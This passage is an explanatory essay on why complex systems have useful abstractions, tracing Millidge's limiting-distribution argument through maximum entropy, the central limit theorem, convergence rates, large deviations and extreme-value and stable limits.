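# Why complex systems might have useful, objective abstractions: the argument from limiting distributions

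## What is the argument, and what does it try to explain?

An abstraction is a small set of numbers or variables that can be used in place of a much larger system to answer certain questions about it. Temperature is part of a common abstraction of a gas, and the inflation rate is part of one for an economy. Probability theory may explain why such summaries work so often. When many random influences combine, most of the detail about them is lost, and the result often approaches one of a few familiar probability distributions, called limiting distributions. Each can be fully specified by one to four numbers. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Beren Millidge (2021) argued that this is why complex systems have useful abstractions, and that the numbers specifying the distribution are "natural" facts about a system, useful for many different questions and in some sense objective.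 He built on the work of the biologist Steven Frank, in *The Common Patterns of Nature* (2009), and the physicist E. T. Jaynes.

### The puzzle

A litre of ordinary air contains about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, based on the count per cubic millimetre in *Stability, Emergence and Part-Whole-Reduction* (Hüttemann, Kühn and Terzidis, 2013). Even in the simple terms of classical mechanics, a full description of that gas would need six numbers for each molecule, three for its position and three for its velocity. Each molecule collides with another about every $10^{-10}$ seconds, so the list would be out of date before anyone could read it. But few people need the list, because the volume, the temperature and the number of molecules are enough to predict the pressure. An engineer who also knows what kind of gas it is can work out how fast sound travels through it or how much heat will warm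 it by one degree.

The pressure cannot change unless something about the molecules changes, a dependence philosophers call supervenience. But the molecules change all the time without the pressure changing.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor found this baffling. In a 1997 essay that Hüttemann and colleagues quote, he described "unimaginably complicated to-ings and fro-ings of bits and pieces" which "manage somehow to converge on stable macro-level properties", and he called the "somehow" entirely mysterious. Fodor was mainly defending the special sciences, meaning every science other than fundamental physics. *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (Loewer, 2009) discusses one of his examples. Gresham's law holds that when two kinds of money have the same face value, people hoard the intrinsically more valuable kind and the other stays in circulation. Money can be gold, paper or an entry in a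 computer, and a payment can be a cheque or a spoken promise, so the physical processes behind the law have very little in common. It is puzzling that one regularity should hold across all of them, and Fodor wrote, "I don't even know how to think about why."

The gas and money examples pose slightly different problems. A gas keeps its pressure while its molecules rearrange, which Hüttemann and colleagues call actual stability. Gresham's law would still hold if people made money from something else. This is closer to what they call counterfactual stability, which means that the large-scale behaviour would have been the same with different parts or different forces between them.

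Averaging is part of the answer for the gas. Pressure is an average over a huge number of impacts, and the random fluctuation of an average of $N$ independent contributions shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a litre of air, the fluctuation is about six parts in a trillion, far too small for a pressure gauge to register. But the steadiness of one average doesn't imply that a few such numbers are enough to answer most other questions about the gas. Millidge's argument is about that stronger claim.

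Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, states the claim more precisely. Physics went through a revolution in 1905, and ecology and geology carried on undisturbed, even though plants and rocks would not hold together if matter were not quantum mechanical. Robertson explains this by treating irrelevance as conditional. Molecular details affect what a gas will do, but once someone knows the large-scale facts, many of those details add nothing to the prediction. This is a good statement of what needs explaining, but it leaves open why a gas should have large-scale facts of that kind.

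Jaynes approached the same problem through repeatable experiments. He remarked in a 1985 paper, *Macroscopic Prediction*, that if a large-scale result is reproducible, any microscopic detail that was not reproduced "must be irrelevant for understanding and predicting it". Suppose a student heats a sealed litre of air to 50 °C on Monday and again on Tuesday, and reads the same pressure both times. The student had no control over where the molecules were, and they were in entirely different places on the two days, so their particular positions cannot have mattered to the reading. The remark rules out only what varied between the runs; something that stayed fixed, such as the tightness of the seal, may matter a great deal. It also assumes a repeatable result without explaining why a system with $10^{22}$ parts should ever produce one.

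Some large systems can be understood through a few large-scale quantities, but having many parts is evidently not enough to make this possible. *An Undergraduate Reading Of*, a summary of Jaynes's paper on the forum LessWrong, lists heat conduction, shock waves and lasers among his examples of phenomena that an experimenter can reproduce by controlling a few such quantities. His counterexample, in a passage reproduced in the forum discussion *Naive Comments*, is the economy, which still bewilders people even though they feel they understand the motives of the individuals who produce it.

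### Distributions, parameters and entropy

The explanation uses a few terms from probability theory, which one example can illustrate. If you toss a fair coin twice, the number of heads is 0 with probability 0.25, 1 with probability 0.5 and 2 with probability 0.25. This list is a probability distribution, which gives each possible value a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For a quantity that varies continuously, such as the velocity of a molecule, the distribution is described by a curve, and the area under the curve between two values is the probability that the quantity falls between them.

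A parameter is a number that specifies one distribution from a family. For example, if a bent coin lands heads with probability $\alpha$, two tosses give no heads, one head or two heads with probabilities $(1-\alpha)^2$, $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ and $\alpha^2$. The parameter is $\alpha$. Setting it to 0.5 gives the probabilities for the fair coin, and setting it to 0.9 gives 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81.

The mean is the average of the values, weighted by their probabilities. For the fair coin it is $0 \times 0.25 + 1 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.25 = 1$. The variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. For the fair coin it is $1 \times 0.25 + 0 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. The bent coin with $\alpha = 0.9$ has a mean of 1.8 and a variance of only 0.18, since its results bunch near two heads.

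Entropy, in the sense that the mathematician Claude Shannon gave the word, measures how unpredictable a distribution is. Frank explains it through surprise. An outcome of probability $p$ has a surprise of $-\log p$, which is large when the outcome is rare, and entropy is the average surprise:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

With natural logarithms, the bent coin's rarest result (no heads at all) has a surprise of 4.6 and its most common result has a surprise of 0.21. Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by probability, which is 0.53 for the bent coin and 1.04 for the fair coin. The maximum entropy for three outcomes is $\log 3$, about 1.10, and occurs only when all three are equally likely.

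Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution $p$ is from another distribution $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is 1.02 when $p$ is the fair coin and $q$ is the bent one. Swapping them gives 0.74, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Millidge uses it to measure how far an abstraction's answers are from the true ones.

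In the litre of air, the relevant distribution is that of the molecules' velocities. In still air at room temperature, a nitrogen molecule's velocity along any one direction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 300 metres per second. The distribution is a bell-shaped curve, called normal or Gaussian, and its mean and variance determine it completely. The variance is proportional to the temperature, so a thermometer reading determines the whole curve for nitrogen.

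### From Galton to Millidge

In *Natural Inheritance* (1889), Francis Galton called the bell curve "the supreme law of Unreason" and wrote that "the greater the apparent anarchy, the more perfect is its sway". He also observed that if a large crowd lines up in order of height, the tops of their heads form a smooth curve with fixed proportions. Anyone who measures the people at two known places in the line can then predict the heights everywhere else except at the extreme ends.

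Galton had no general theory of what information a crowd loses and what it keeps. Shannon provided the tool for one in 1948, when he published his entropy formula as part of a theory of communication. Jaynes found Shannon's work in the Princeton library while he was a graduate student in statistical mechanics. He thought it the most important scientific work since the Dirac equation, according to Holmes's *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*. In 1957 Jaynes proposed that the statistical mechanics of Boltzmann and Gibbs was a form of inference. Under his principle of maximum entropy, someone who knows only a few averages should adopt the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the averages, because any other choice would assume more than they know.

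Jaynes later applied the idea to Galton's curve, the Gaussian. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. So, he wrote in a passage that Frank quotes, any operation that discards information but conserves the variance brings a distribution "inexorably closer to a Gaussian". The best-known case is the central limit theorem, which concerns sums of many random quantities.

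Frank, an evolutionary biologist, wanted to explain why the same few distributions turn up in data on the age at which cancers appear, changes in proteins, and the numbers of species in a habitat. He traced this to aggregation, the combining of many small contributions into one observed quantity. Aggregation preserves only certain information, which determines the shape of the distribution. If it preserves only the mean and variance, the distribution is Gaussian. If it preserves only the mean of a positive quantity, the distribution is exponential, and if it preserves only the average logarithm, the distribution is a power law. Frank described the underlying probability theory as relatively uncontroversial and his interpretations of particular biological patterns as open to revision.

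He later revised the theory too. His paper *How to read probability distributions as statements about process* (2014) still describes each additional random perturbation as increasing the entropy of the observations until it can increase no further. But in *The Price equation program*, Frank (2018) objects that the constraints in a maximum entropy calculation "simply describe the patterns in the data" and don't explain how the patterns arise. By then he preferred to start from invariance, meaning the changes that leave a pattern the same, and *Invariance in ecological pattern* (2019) treats maximum entropy as a special case of that approach. Millidge kept the maximum entropy version, so the objection is relevant to his argument too.

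Millidge was a researcher at Oxford's brain network dynamics unit when he wrote the paper. Most of it is about defining abstractions and learning them from data, and his argument for why they exist takes up the third section. Frank had explained why data follow so few curves, and Millidge used the same reason to explain why short summaries of large systems answer so many questions. He says he owes more to Frank's papers than a citation can show, and credits John Wentworth's essays on LessWrong with getting him interested in abstraction.

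### The five steps

Laid out in order, with the litre of air as the example, the argument runs as follows.

1. Noise and interaction erase most information about the parts. Each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about the molecules' paths, and before long a record of where they started is useless for working out where they are.
2. A few quantities survive. Collisions pass energy from one molecule to another, but the total energy in a closed, insulated box stays the same.
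3. The distribution therefore approaches one of a few forms, which the surviving quantities fix. The velocities settle into the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, and the average energy determines its one free parameter, the temperature.
4. Many questions about the system depend only on that distribution, so its parameters answer them. The pressure depends on how often and how hard molecules strike the wall, whichever molecules they happen to be.
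5. The parameters are therefore objective macro-level facts, meaning facts about the system as a whole that a person can state without describing its parts one by one. On this view the air really has a temperature, just as each molecule really has a position.

The erasure in step 1 does not require nature to be random. In Millidge's account, an observer's ignorance of the starting state has the same effect, because chaotic motion increases that ignorance until it reaches the limit set by the conserved quantities. However, the observer must be far enough away, in space or time, for enough interactions to accumulate between the parts and the observer. The average energy of the gas is a poor guide to the next few collisions of a single molecule, but it is enough for a scientist outside the box who is interested in the gas's large-scale properties. An alien in a far-off galaxy has no use for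 any property of the box, and can describe our whole region of space by properties such as the mass and brightness of the Milky Way. Whether a summary is good therefore depends on where the observer is, which is in slight tension with the word "objective" in step 5.

Millidge calls this "simply an intuitive sketch of an argument", though he thinks it makes a strong case. His main doubt concerns systems with several layers. The distributions at one level might act as the parts of a higher level, which would settle into a distribution of its own with a few new parameters, and so on upwards. Millidge writes that it "remains unknown" whether such composite distributions keep a form that a few numbers can describe, and he leaves the question to future work. This is a large gap, because the cases that the special sciences deal with, such as money, minds and living things, are all layered in this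 way, while a gas is about the easiest example available.

### Mathematics, observation and philosophy

Different steps of the argument need different kinds of evidence. The convergence in step 3 is a mathematical question. The limiting form either follows from exact assumptions about how the contributions combine and what the combination preserves, or it doesn't, and no measurement could overturn a proof.

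Steps 1 and 2 are mostly empirical. A mathematician can prove that mixing erases information in a model, but only observation can settle whether a real gas, forest or market behaves like the model. Observation is also needed to establish which quantities survive the mixing. For a gas, we know from physics that energy is conserved, because the laws of nature do not change with time. It is harder to establish what survives in the case of wealth. Above some minimum, wealth often follows a power law, which would make sense if aggregation preserved the average logarithm of people's wealth, but there is no conservation law for that quantity. A researcher who infers what survived from the shape of the curve, and then explains the curve by what survived, is reasoning in a circle. Frank's later complaint applies most strongly here.

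Step 4 combines a claim that is true by definition with an empirical one. If a question is only about the distribution, then by definition the parameters that fix the distribution also fix the answer. The claim that *many* of the questions people ask are of this kind is empirical, and it is partly about people. Someone who wants to know whether a particular molecule will escape through a valve in the next second can get only a probability from the temperature and density.

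Step 5 is a philosophical claim. Jaynes proposed maximum entropy as a rule for what to believe given limited information, while Millidge also treats it as a description of what noisy systems do. If it is only a rule for belief, the numbers it yields may depend as much on the investigator's knowledge as on the gas. There is a similar disagreement in the literature on Fodor. Loewer rejects the idea that special sciences have laws over and above those of physics, and contrasts it with a more modest view that these sciences describe the parts of the physical order that are especially salient to humans. Robertson maintains that the irrelevance of molecular detail is a feature of the world and doesn't depend on the limits of human minds.

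## What does adding up many independent quantities erase, and what does it keep?

Mathematicians can prove Millidge's first two steps in at least one case, where the contributions are added together and are independent, meaning that the value of one doesn't help predict another. In this case, they know exactly what the total loses and what it keeps.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The Math That Explains Why Bell Curves Are Everywhere*, Abraham de Moivre, a French refugee who advised gamblers in early 18th-century London, worked out that the number of heads in a long run of coin tosses follows a bell-shaped distribution. In 1810, Pierre-Simon Laplace extended the result to averages of almost any random quantity. For example, a single die roll has a flat distribution, because every face is equally likely. But if you roll the die ten times, take the average and repeat this many times, the averages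 will form something close to a bell curve centred on 3.5.

### The average and what is left over

Suppose a Geiger counter near a weak radioactive source clicks once a second on average. The wait between clicks follows an exponential distribution, with density $e^{-x}$ for a wait of $x$ seconds, so short waits are common and long ones increasingly rare. The mean and variance are both 1. The curve peaks at zero and has only one tail, so it is not bell-shaped.

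Now take the average of $n$ waits. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total has variance $n\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one wait. Dividing the total by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so the average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The chance that the average misses the true mean by more than any fixed margin therefore shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, which is the law of large numbers. Chebyshev's inequality bounds that chance by $\sigma^2/(n\varepsilon^2)$ for a margin of $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 waits and a margin of 5% of the mean, the bound is 4%, and the true chance is below one in a million. The typical fluctuation relative to the mean $\mu$ is $\sigma/(\mu\sqrt{n})$, or 10% for 100 waits and 1% for 10,000. The same $1/\sqrt{n}$ shrinkage keeps the pressure of a gas steady.

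The law of large numbers yields a single number and leaves open how the remaining errors behave. The central limit theorem deals with those errors by magnifying them. Harvard University's *Central limit theorem*, lecture notes by Oliver Knill (2026), state it for quantities $X_1, X_2, \dots$ that are independent, share one distribution and have a finite variance. Subtract the mean from the sum and divide by its standard deviation:

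$$Z_n = \frac{X_1 + \dots + X_n - n\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} .$$

As $n$ grows, the probability that $Z_n$ lies below any given value approaches the area to the left of that value under the normal curve with mean 0 and variance 1. So 100 waits will take a total of between 90 and 110 seconds about two-thirds of the time. If the individual quantities have infinite variance, their sums can approach other limits.

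That forecast uses only the mean and variance of a single wait. A machine could instead toss a fair coin before each click to decide whether to wait 0 or 2 seconds. Its waits would also have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so the theorem gives the same forecast for the machine as for the radioactive source.

Someone who records only that 100 waits total 103 seconds can't recover the individual waits, because infinitely many lists of 100 waits have that total. The central limit theorem implies that even someone who records many such totals will learn very little about the distribution the individual waits came from.

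### Why the variance survives

The simplest explanation uses cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution's shape. They are the coefficients $\kappa_r$ in the expansion

$$K(t) = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tX}\right] = \kappa_1 t + \frac{\kappa_2 t^2}{2!} + \frac{\kappa_3 t^3}{3!} + \frac{\kappa_4 t^4}{4!} + \dots$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the mean. The first two cumulants are the mean and the variance. The third measures asymmetry and the fourth measures the weight of the tails. In his notebook page *Central Limit Theorem(s)* (2024), the statistician Cosma Shalizi proves the theorem from two properties of $K$. When two quantities are independent, the mean of $e^{t(X+Y)}$ is the product of the separate means, so the logarithms add and the cumulants add too. And dividing a quantity by a number $c$ divides its $r$-th cumulant by $c^r$.

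A sum of $n$ terms therefore has $r$-th cumulant $n\kappa_r$. Dividing the sum by $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ gives

$$\kappa_r(Z_n) = \frac{n\,\kappa_r}{(\sigma\sqrt{n})^r} = \frac{\kappa_r}{\sigma^r}\, n^{1-r/2} .$$

The exponent is zero for the variance, $-1/2$ for the third cumulant, $-1$ for the fourth, and more negative for each later cumulant. In the limit only the variance is left, and the normal distribution is the only distribution whose cumulants beyond the second are all zero.

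For a single wait between clicks, the $r$-th cumulant is $(r-1)!$. The skewness (the third standardised cumulant) is 2, and the excess kurtosis (the fourth) is 6. For the total of 100 waits, they fall to $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$ and $6/100 = 0.06$, and for the total of 10,000 waits, to 0.02 and 0.0006.

Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{n}$ keeps its variance fixed as $n$ grows, and a different divisor would make the variance grow or shrink. But the higher cumulants would still vanish *relative* to the variance, so the shape of the curve would be the same. The choice of scale does affect which quantity an observer notices. Someone who reads the average waiting time to the nearest second will see only the mean. A finer instrument would show the variance, and an even finer one, with enough measurements, could detect the remaining skewness.

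Kreinovich and Kosheleva (2021, *Limit Theorems as Blessing of Dimensionality*) argue more generally that adding random influences at first makes their combined effect harder to calculate, because it depends on the details of each. Once there are enough of them, the answer becomes simple again. They also warn that many problems never reach that stage, and that nobody has a general account of which ones do.

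The cumulant proof has a gap, as Shalizi acknowledges, because it works only if all the cumulants exist. The standard proof avoids this by using the Fourier transform, which represents a distribution as a combination of waves. Write $F(s)$ for the strength of the wave with frequency $s$. Adding independent quantities multiplies their transforms, so the transform of a sum of $n$ terms is $F(s)^n$. At frequency zero, $F$ is always exactly 1, since the probabilities add up to 1. At other frequencies its size is usually smaller, and repeated multiplication wipes it out: $0.9^{100}$ is about 0.00003. Only the waves very close to frequency zero survive, and there $F(s)$ is approximately $1 - \sigma^2 s^2/2$ when the mean is zero. After rescaling, the transform of the sum becomes

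$$\left(1 - \frac{s^2}{2n}\right)^n \longrightarrow e^{-s^2/2},$$

which is the transform of the normal curve. This version needs only a finite variance.

Frank illustrates the smoothing with a deliberately irregular density made of three flat blocks with empty gaps between them. The middle block holds two thirds of the probability, the left one 22% and the right one 11%. The sharp edges and gaps depend on high-frequency waves, so they disappear quickly as draws are added together. The density for the sum of two draws still has gaps, but they close with three draws, and the curve approaches a smooth bell curve as Frank adds more.

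The example favors the theorem slightly more than it appears to, because the density of the three blocks is close to normal from the start by two measures. Frank's numbers give it a skewness of about 0.01 and an excess kurtosis of about −0.2. The exponential curve is smooth wherever it is positive, but its skewness is 2, and many more terms must be added before the sum's distribution looks like a bell.

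### Does entropy really rise?

In Jaynes's account of the central limit theorem, adding up independent quantities pushes entropy towards its maximum. Shalizi lists the normal curve's maximum entropy property among explanations for the theorem, but adds "So what?" The question is fair, because the fact that the normal curve has maximum entropy doesn't by itself show that sums move towards it.

The entropy of a continuous quantity is $-\int p(x)\log p(x)\,dx$, and when the variance is 1 its largest possible value is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e)$, about 1.419. The relative entropy from $Z_n$ to the normal curve is the difference between this maximum and the entropy of $Z_n$. Barron (1986) proved in *Entropy and the Central Limit Theorem* that this difference falls to zero as $n$ grows.

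Besides independence, a shared distribution and finite variance, his theorem requires at least one of the sums to have a density with finite entropy, as Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2013) state in *Rate of convergence and Edgeworth-type expansion in the entropic central limit theorem*. Coin tosses don't meet this condition. The number of heads is a whole number, so it has no density, and its relative entropy to a smooth curve is infinite however many tosses there are. *Entropy and the discrete central limit theorem* (Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, 2021) handles this case by comparing the sum with a normal curve cut into matching steps.

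It was much harder to prove that the entropy of the standardised sum never falls when another term is added. An inequality that Shannon published in 1948 implies that the standardised sum of two terms has at least as much entropy as one term alone. The same holds for every doubling, from 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, because blocks of terms can be treated as single terms. The inequality does not cover the step from two terms to three, which *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016) describes as unproved for over fifty years. Artstein (2005), summarising a talk on the problem, traces it to Shannon and credits Elliott Lieb with stating it as a formal conjecture in 1978. *Solution of Shannon's problem on the monotonicity of entropy* (Artstein, Ball and colleagues, 2004) proved the conjecture for independent quantities with the same distribution and a finite variance.

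For the waits between clicks, the formula for the entropy of a sum of exponential variables gives these values:

| Number of waits | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Entropy of $Z_n$ | Relative entropy to the normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 1.000 | 0.419 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 3.00 | 1.231 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.385 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1.416 | 0.0033 |

Relative entropy measures how fast evidence against the normal curve builds up. Suppose someone starts with even odds between the true distribution and a normal one. Observing single waits, they would typically need about 11 before the odds reached 100 to 1 in favour of the true distribution. Observing only totals of 100 waits, they would need about 1,400 totals, or 140,000 clicks. "Erased" is therefore a little too strong for any finite sum, since someone who knew the exact distribution of the 100-wait total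 could multiply its skewness by 10 and recover the original skewness of 2. In practice, few people would ever collect enough data to find the information that remains.

The rate of dilution depends on the starting distribution. Bobkov and colleagues proved that if the fourth moment (the mean of $X^4$) is finite, the relative entropy is close to the squared skewness of a single term divided by $12n$. For a symmetric distribution with a finite sixth moment, it falls at least as fast as $1/n^2$. If we assume only that the variance is finite, the theorem still guarantees that the detail disappears eventually, but the relative entropy can fall arbitrarily slowly.

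### How fast, and when no term may dominate

A slightly stronger assumption gives a definite speed. Suppose each term has mean 0, variance 1 and a finite value of $\beta = \mathbb{E}|X|^3$. Andrew Berry in 1941 and Carl-Gustav Esseen in 1942 independently proved that

$$\sup_x \left| P(Z_n \le x) - \Phi(x) \right| \le \frac{C\beta}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the normal curve to the left of $x$ and $C$ is the same constant for every distribution. The left side is the largest error that the normal curve can make in the probability of falling below any threshold.

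Mathematicians have spent decades reducing $C$. *The Berry–Esseen constant*, an online table of the records, starts at 0.82 in 1967 and ends at 0.4690, which Irina Shevtsova reached in 2013. Esseen had shown in 1956 that $C$ can't be lower than about 0.4097. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, September 2026) proves that this lower limit is the correct constant for all sufficiently large $n$. The threshold is about $2e^{10^{17}}$, a number with more than 40 quadrillion digits, so 0.4690 is still the best known constant for any sample that someone could collect. The conjecture for every $n$ remains open.

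For the waits, $\beta$ is about 2.41, so the bound at $n = 100$ is 0.113, but the actual largest error is only about 0.013. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, $\beta$ is 1, the bound is 0.047 and the actual largest error is 0.040. So at $n = 100$ the normal curve fits the symmetric coin tosses worse than it fits the lopsided exponential waits.

Coin tosses approach the bell curve slowly because heads come in whole numbers. Quanta Magazine puts the chance of getting between 45 and 55 heads in 100 tosses at about 68%, the area under the bell curve between those points. Adding up the exact probabilities, including those for 45 and 55, gives 72.9%. The coin's cumulative probabilities rise in steps while the normal curve's rise smoothly, and the steps narrow only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Different convergence rates in the central limit theorem* (Peyré, 2026) measures the total area between the two cumulative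 curves, both for the coin and for a quantity spread evenly over an interval, each symmetric with mean 0 and variance 1. The area is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for the coin. For the evenly spread quantity, which has no steps, it is about $0.0755/n$, and its leading part comes from the fourth cumulant. At $n = 100$ the coin's error is about 66 times larger.

So far every term has had the same distribution, which is rarely true of influences on a person's height or a forest's growth. Vershynin's *Two Friendly Proofs of the Berry–Esseen Theorem* covers terms with different distributions. If the terms have mean zero and their sum has variance 1, the error is at most a constant times the sum of $\mathbb{E}|X_k|^3$ over all terms. This bound is small only when no single term is likely to be large.

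The Lindeberg condition captures the same idea without requiring third moments. For any fixed fraction of the total's standard deviation, however small, the share of the total variance that comes from single contributions larger than that must shrink to zero as the number of terms grows. If the terms are independent, have finite variances and meet this condition, the distribution of their standardised sum approaches the normal curve. *Entropy Inequalities and the Central Limit Theorem* gives a sufficient condition for such sums to converge in relative entropy as well.

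Frank paraphrases the condition as a requirement that no single variance dominate the average, which is a little too weak. If an insurer has $n$ policies, each with a $1/n$ chance of producing one claim in a year, every policy contributes the same tiny variance, so none dominates. But as $n$ grows, the number of claims approaches a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 rather than a normal distribution, and about 37% of years have no claims. The Lindeberg condition fails because a single claim is as large as the standard deviation of the total.

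### Rare events keep the detail

The Berry–Esseen bound limits the absolute error in a probability. An error of 0.013 hardly matters if the true probability is 0.5, but it makes the estimate worthless if the true probability is one in a million. For totals far from the mean, the normal curve can be wrong by enormous factors.

Cramér's theorem on large deviations describes what happens there. For a value $x$ above the mean, the chance that the average of $n$ terms is at least $x$ behaves roughly as $e^{-nJ(x)}$, where

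$$J(x) = \max_t \left[\, xt - K(t) \,\right] .$$

$K$ is the same function that generates the cumulants. The theorem assumes that $K(t)$ is finite for some positive $t$, which rules out distributions with very heavy tails. Since $J$ depends on the whole of $K$, it depends on every cumulant of the original distribution. Shalizi shows that near the mean, $J(x)$ is approximately $(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and putting that into $e^{-nJ(x)}$ gives the normal curve. The normal curve is therefore a local approximation that keeps only the first term of a series.

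For the radioactive source, $K(t) = -\log(1-t)$ and $J(x) = x - 1 - \log x$. The chance that 100 waits take at least 200 seconds in total, twice the expected time, depends on $J(2)$, which is 0.307, while the normal approximation gives 0.5. Multiplying by 100 and taking exponentials turns this difference into a factor of more than a hundred million. The coin-tossing machine, which waits either 0 or 2 seconds, can reach 200 seconds only if all 100 tosses give a 2-second wait, so its chance is exactly $2^{-100}$.

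| Chance that 100 waits take at least | 110 seconds | 130 seconds | 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive source | 0.158 | 0.0028 | $1.8 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| Normal curve | 0.159 | 0.0013 | $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$ |
| Coin-tossing machine | 0.184 | 0.0018 | $7.9 \times 10^{-31}$ |

The source and the machine have the same mean and variance, and the answers for the two are fairly close at 110 seconds. At 200 seconds the answers differ by a factor of about two thousand trillion, so knowing the mean and variance is almost no help there.

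Adding more terms pushes the problem further out, but slowly. For the waits, the normal curve gives roughly the right proportions only within a number of standard deviations that grows as the sixth root of $n$, which is about 2 for 100 waits and 10 for a million. With as many independent contributions as there are molecules in a litre of air, it would be more than 5,000, and nobody will ever see a fluctuation that large. But an insurer with a few hundred large policies needs to know the shape of the distribution of individual claims, as well as its mean and variance, to estimate how likely the year's claims are to exceed its reserves.

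## How few are the limiting forms?

Step 3 of the argument is that an aggregate approaches one of what Millidge calls "a few well known limiting aggregate distributions". The normal distribution is one of them. Other kinds of aggregation have their own limit theorems, and most of those limits also need only one to four parameters. But the theorems depend on an easily missed assumption about the contributions, and without it there are infinitely many possible limits.

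### Counting, merging and multiplying

The Poisson limit for an insurer's claim count doesn't require every policy to carry the same risk. Suppose the policies are independent and policy $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of producing a claim this year. If the number of policies grows while each chance shrinks and their sum settles at $\lambda$, the probability of $k$ claims approaches

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!} .$$

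The only parameter is $\lambda$, the expected number of claims. An insurer with 5,000 careful drivers and 5,000 reckless ones would therefore have almost the same distribution of claim counts as one with 10,000 average drivers. Lucien Le Cam proved in 1960 that the Poisson formula misstates the probability of any set of outcomes by at most $\sum p_i^2$. For 10,000 policies that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a claim, this bound is 0.0001.

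The Palm–Khintchine theorem covers merged streams of events. For example, a building might have 1,000 light bulbs, each lasting between 900 and 1,100 days, with every length in that range equally likely. A caretaker replaces each bulb when it fails, and the bulbs are at unrelated points in their lives. Failures in any one socket are almost regular, but failures across the building, about one a day, are close to a Poisson process. In such a process, events arrive at a constant average rate whatever has happened before, and the gaps between them follow an exponential distribution. The exponential formula gives a 4.98% chance of three days without a failure, and the true figure is 4.96%.

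However, the bulbs' regularity reappears over longer periods. A Poisson process would produce an average of 1,000 failures in 1,000 days, with a standard deviation of about 32. In the building, the standard deviation is only about 7, because nearly every bulb fails once in that time. The bulbs' mix of ages also matters. Frank suggests that a machine that stops when any essential part fails will often have an exponential lifetime, but if all 1,000 bulbs were new on the same day, none would fail for 900 days.

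The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so the central limit theorem also applies to products. If a quantity is the product of many independent positive factors whose logarithms have finite variance, and no factor dominates, then the logarithm of the quantity is approximately normal. The quantity is therefore approximately lognormal, with two parameters, the mean and variance of its logarithm.

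Suppose an investment gains 50% or loses 40% each year with equal probability. After 100 years, the median outcome is about 0.5% of the starting sum, but a few enormous gains raise the mean to about 130 times the starting sum. The lognormal approximation gives the right median but overstates the mean, at 186 times the starting sum, even though the central limit theorem holds for the logarithm of the investment's value.

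Two numbers are enough to identify the distribution here only because we already know from the theorem that it is lognormal. Bouchaud and Potters point out in *Theory of Financial Risk* that even a complete list of a lognormal's moments (the means of $X$, $X^2$, $X^3$ and so on) doesn't identify it, since other distributions have the same moments.

### The largest of many values

Engineers who design a bridge care about the strongest wind it will face, and the total of all the winds is no use to them. If each of $n$ independent values stays below $x$ with probability $F(x)$, the largest stays below $x$ with probability $F(x)^n$. Choose $x$ so that a single value exceeds it with probability $t/n$. Then

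$$F(x)^n = \left(1 - \frac{t}{n}\right)^n \longrightarrow e^{-t} .$$

The limit therefore depends only on how the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $x$ rises, not on the centre of the distribution. The case of sums is nearly the opposite, since the normal curve describes the centre of a sum's distribution well and its tails badly.

After a suitable shift and change of scale, the largest value can have only three types of limit:

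- The Gumbel distribution, $\exp(-e^{-x})$, is the usual limit when the tail is thinner than any power law, as it is for exponential, normal and gamma distributions.
- The Fréchet distribution, $\exp(-x^{-\alpha})$ for positive $x$, is the limit when the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^{\alpha}$.
- The Weibull distribution, $\exp(-(-x)^{\alpha})$ for negative $x$, is the limit when the values have a ceiling and the probability near it falls as a power of the distance to it.

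The types differ greatly in how large the maximum typically gets. The longest of 10,000 waits between the Geiger counter's clicks is typically about 9 seconds. For a power law that starts at 1, Bouchaud and Potters show that the largest of $n$ values is typically about $n^{1/\alpha}$. With 10,000 values, that is about 460 when $\alpha = 1.5$ and 100 million when $\alpha = 0.5$. The power-law case holds for every positive $\alpha$, although Frank restricts it to $\alpha$ below 2. When $\alpha = 3$, for example, the sum approaches a normal distribution while the maximum approaches a Fréchet distribution.

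Some familiar distributions have no limiting law for their maxima. The largest of a million independent Poisson counts with a mean of 1 is 8, 9 or 10 about 99% of the time. As the number of counts grows, the largest is almost always one of two neighbouring whole numbers, and the odds between them keep rising and falling. Shifting and rescaling the maximum can't give it a single smooth limit.

### Sums with infinite variance

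When large values are common enough, the variance is infinite and the ordinary central limit theorem fails. Frank's example is a quantity that exceeds $k$ with probability $1/k$. The next value may be larger than the sum of all the previous ones, however many there are.

Sums of such quantities can still have limits, called Lévy stable distributions. Suppose the chance that $|X|$ exceeds $x$ falls as $1/x^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 2. The sum of $n$ terms must then be divided by $n^{1/\alpha}$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$, and its limit has four parameters: the exponent $\alpha$, a measure of asymmetry, a location and a scale. The limit preserves the exponent and the size of the tails, which adds up across terms much as the variance does in the ordinary case.

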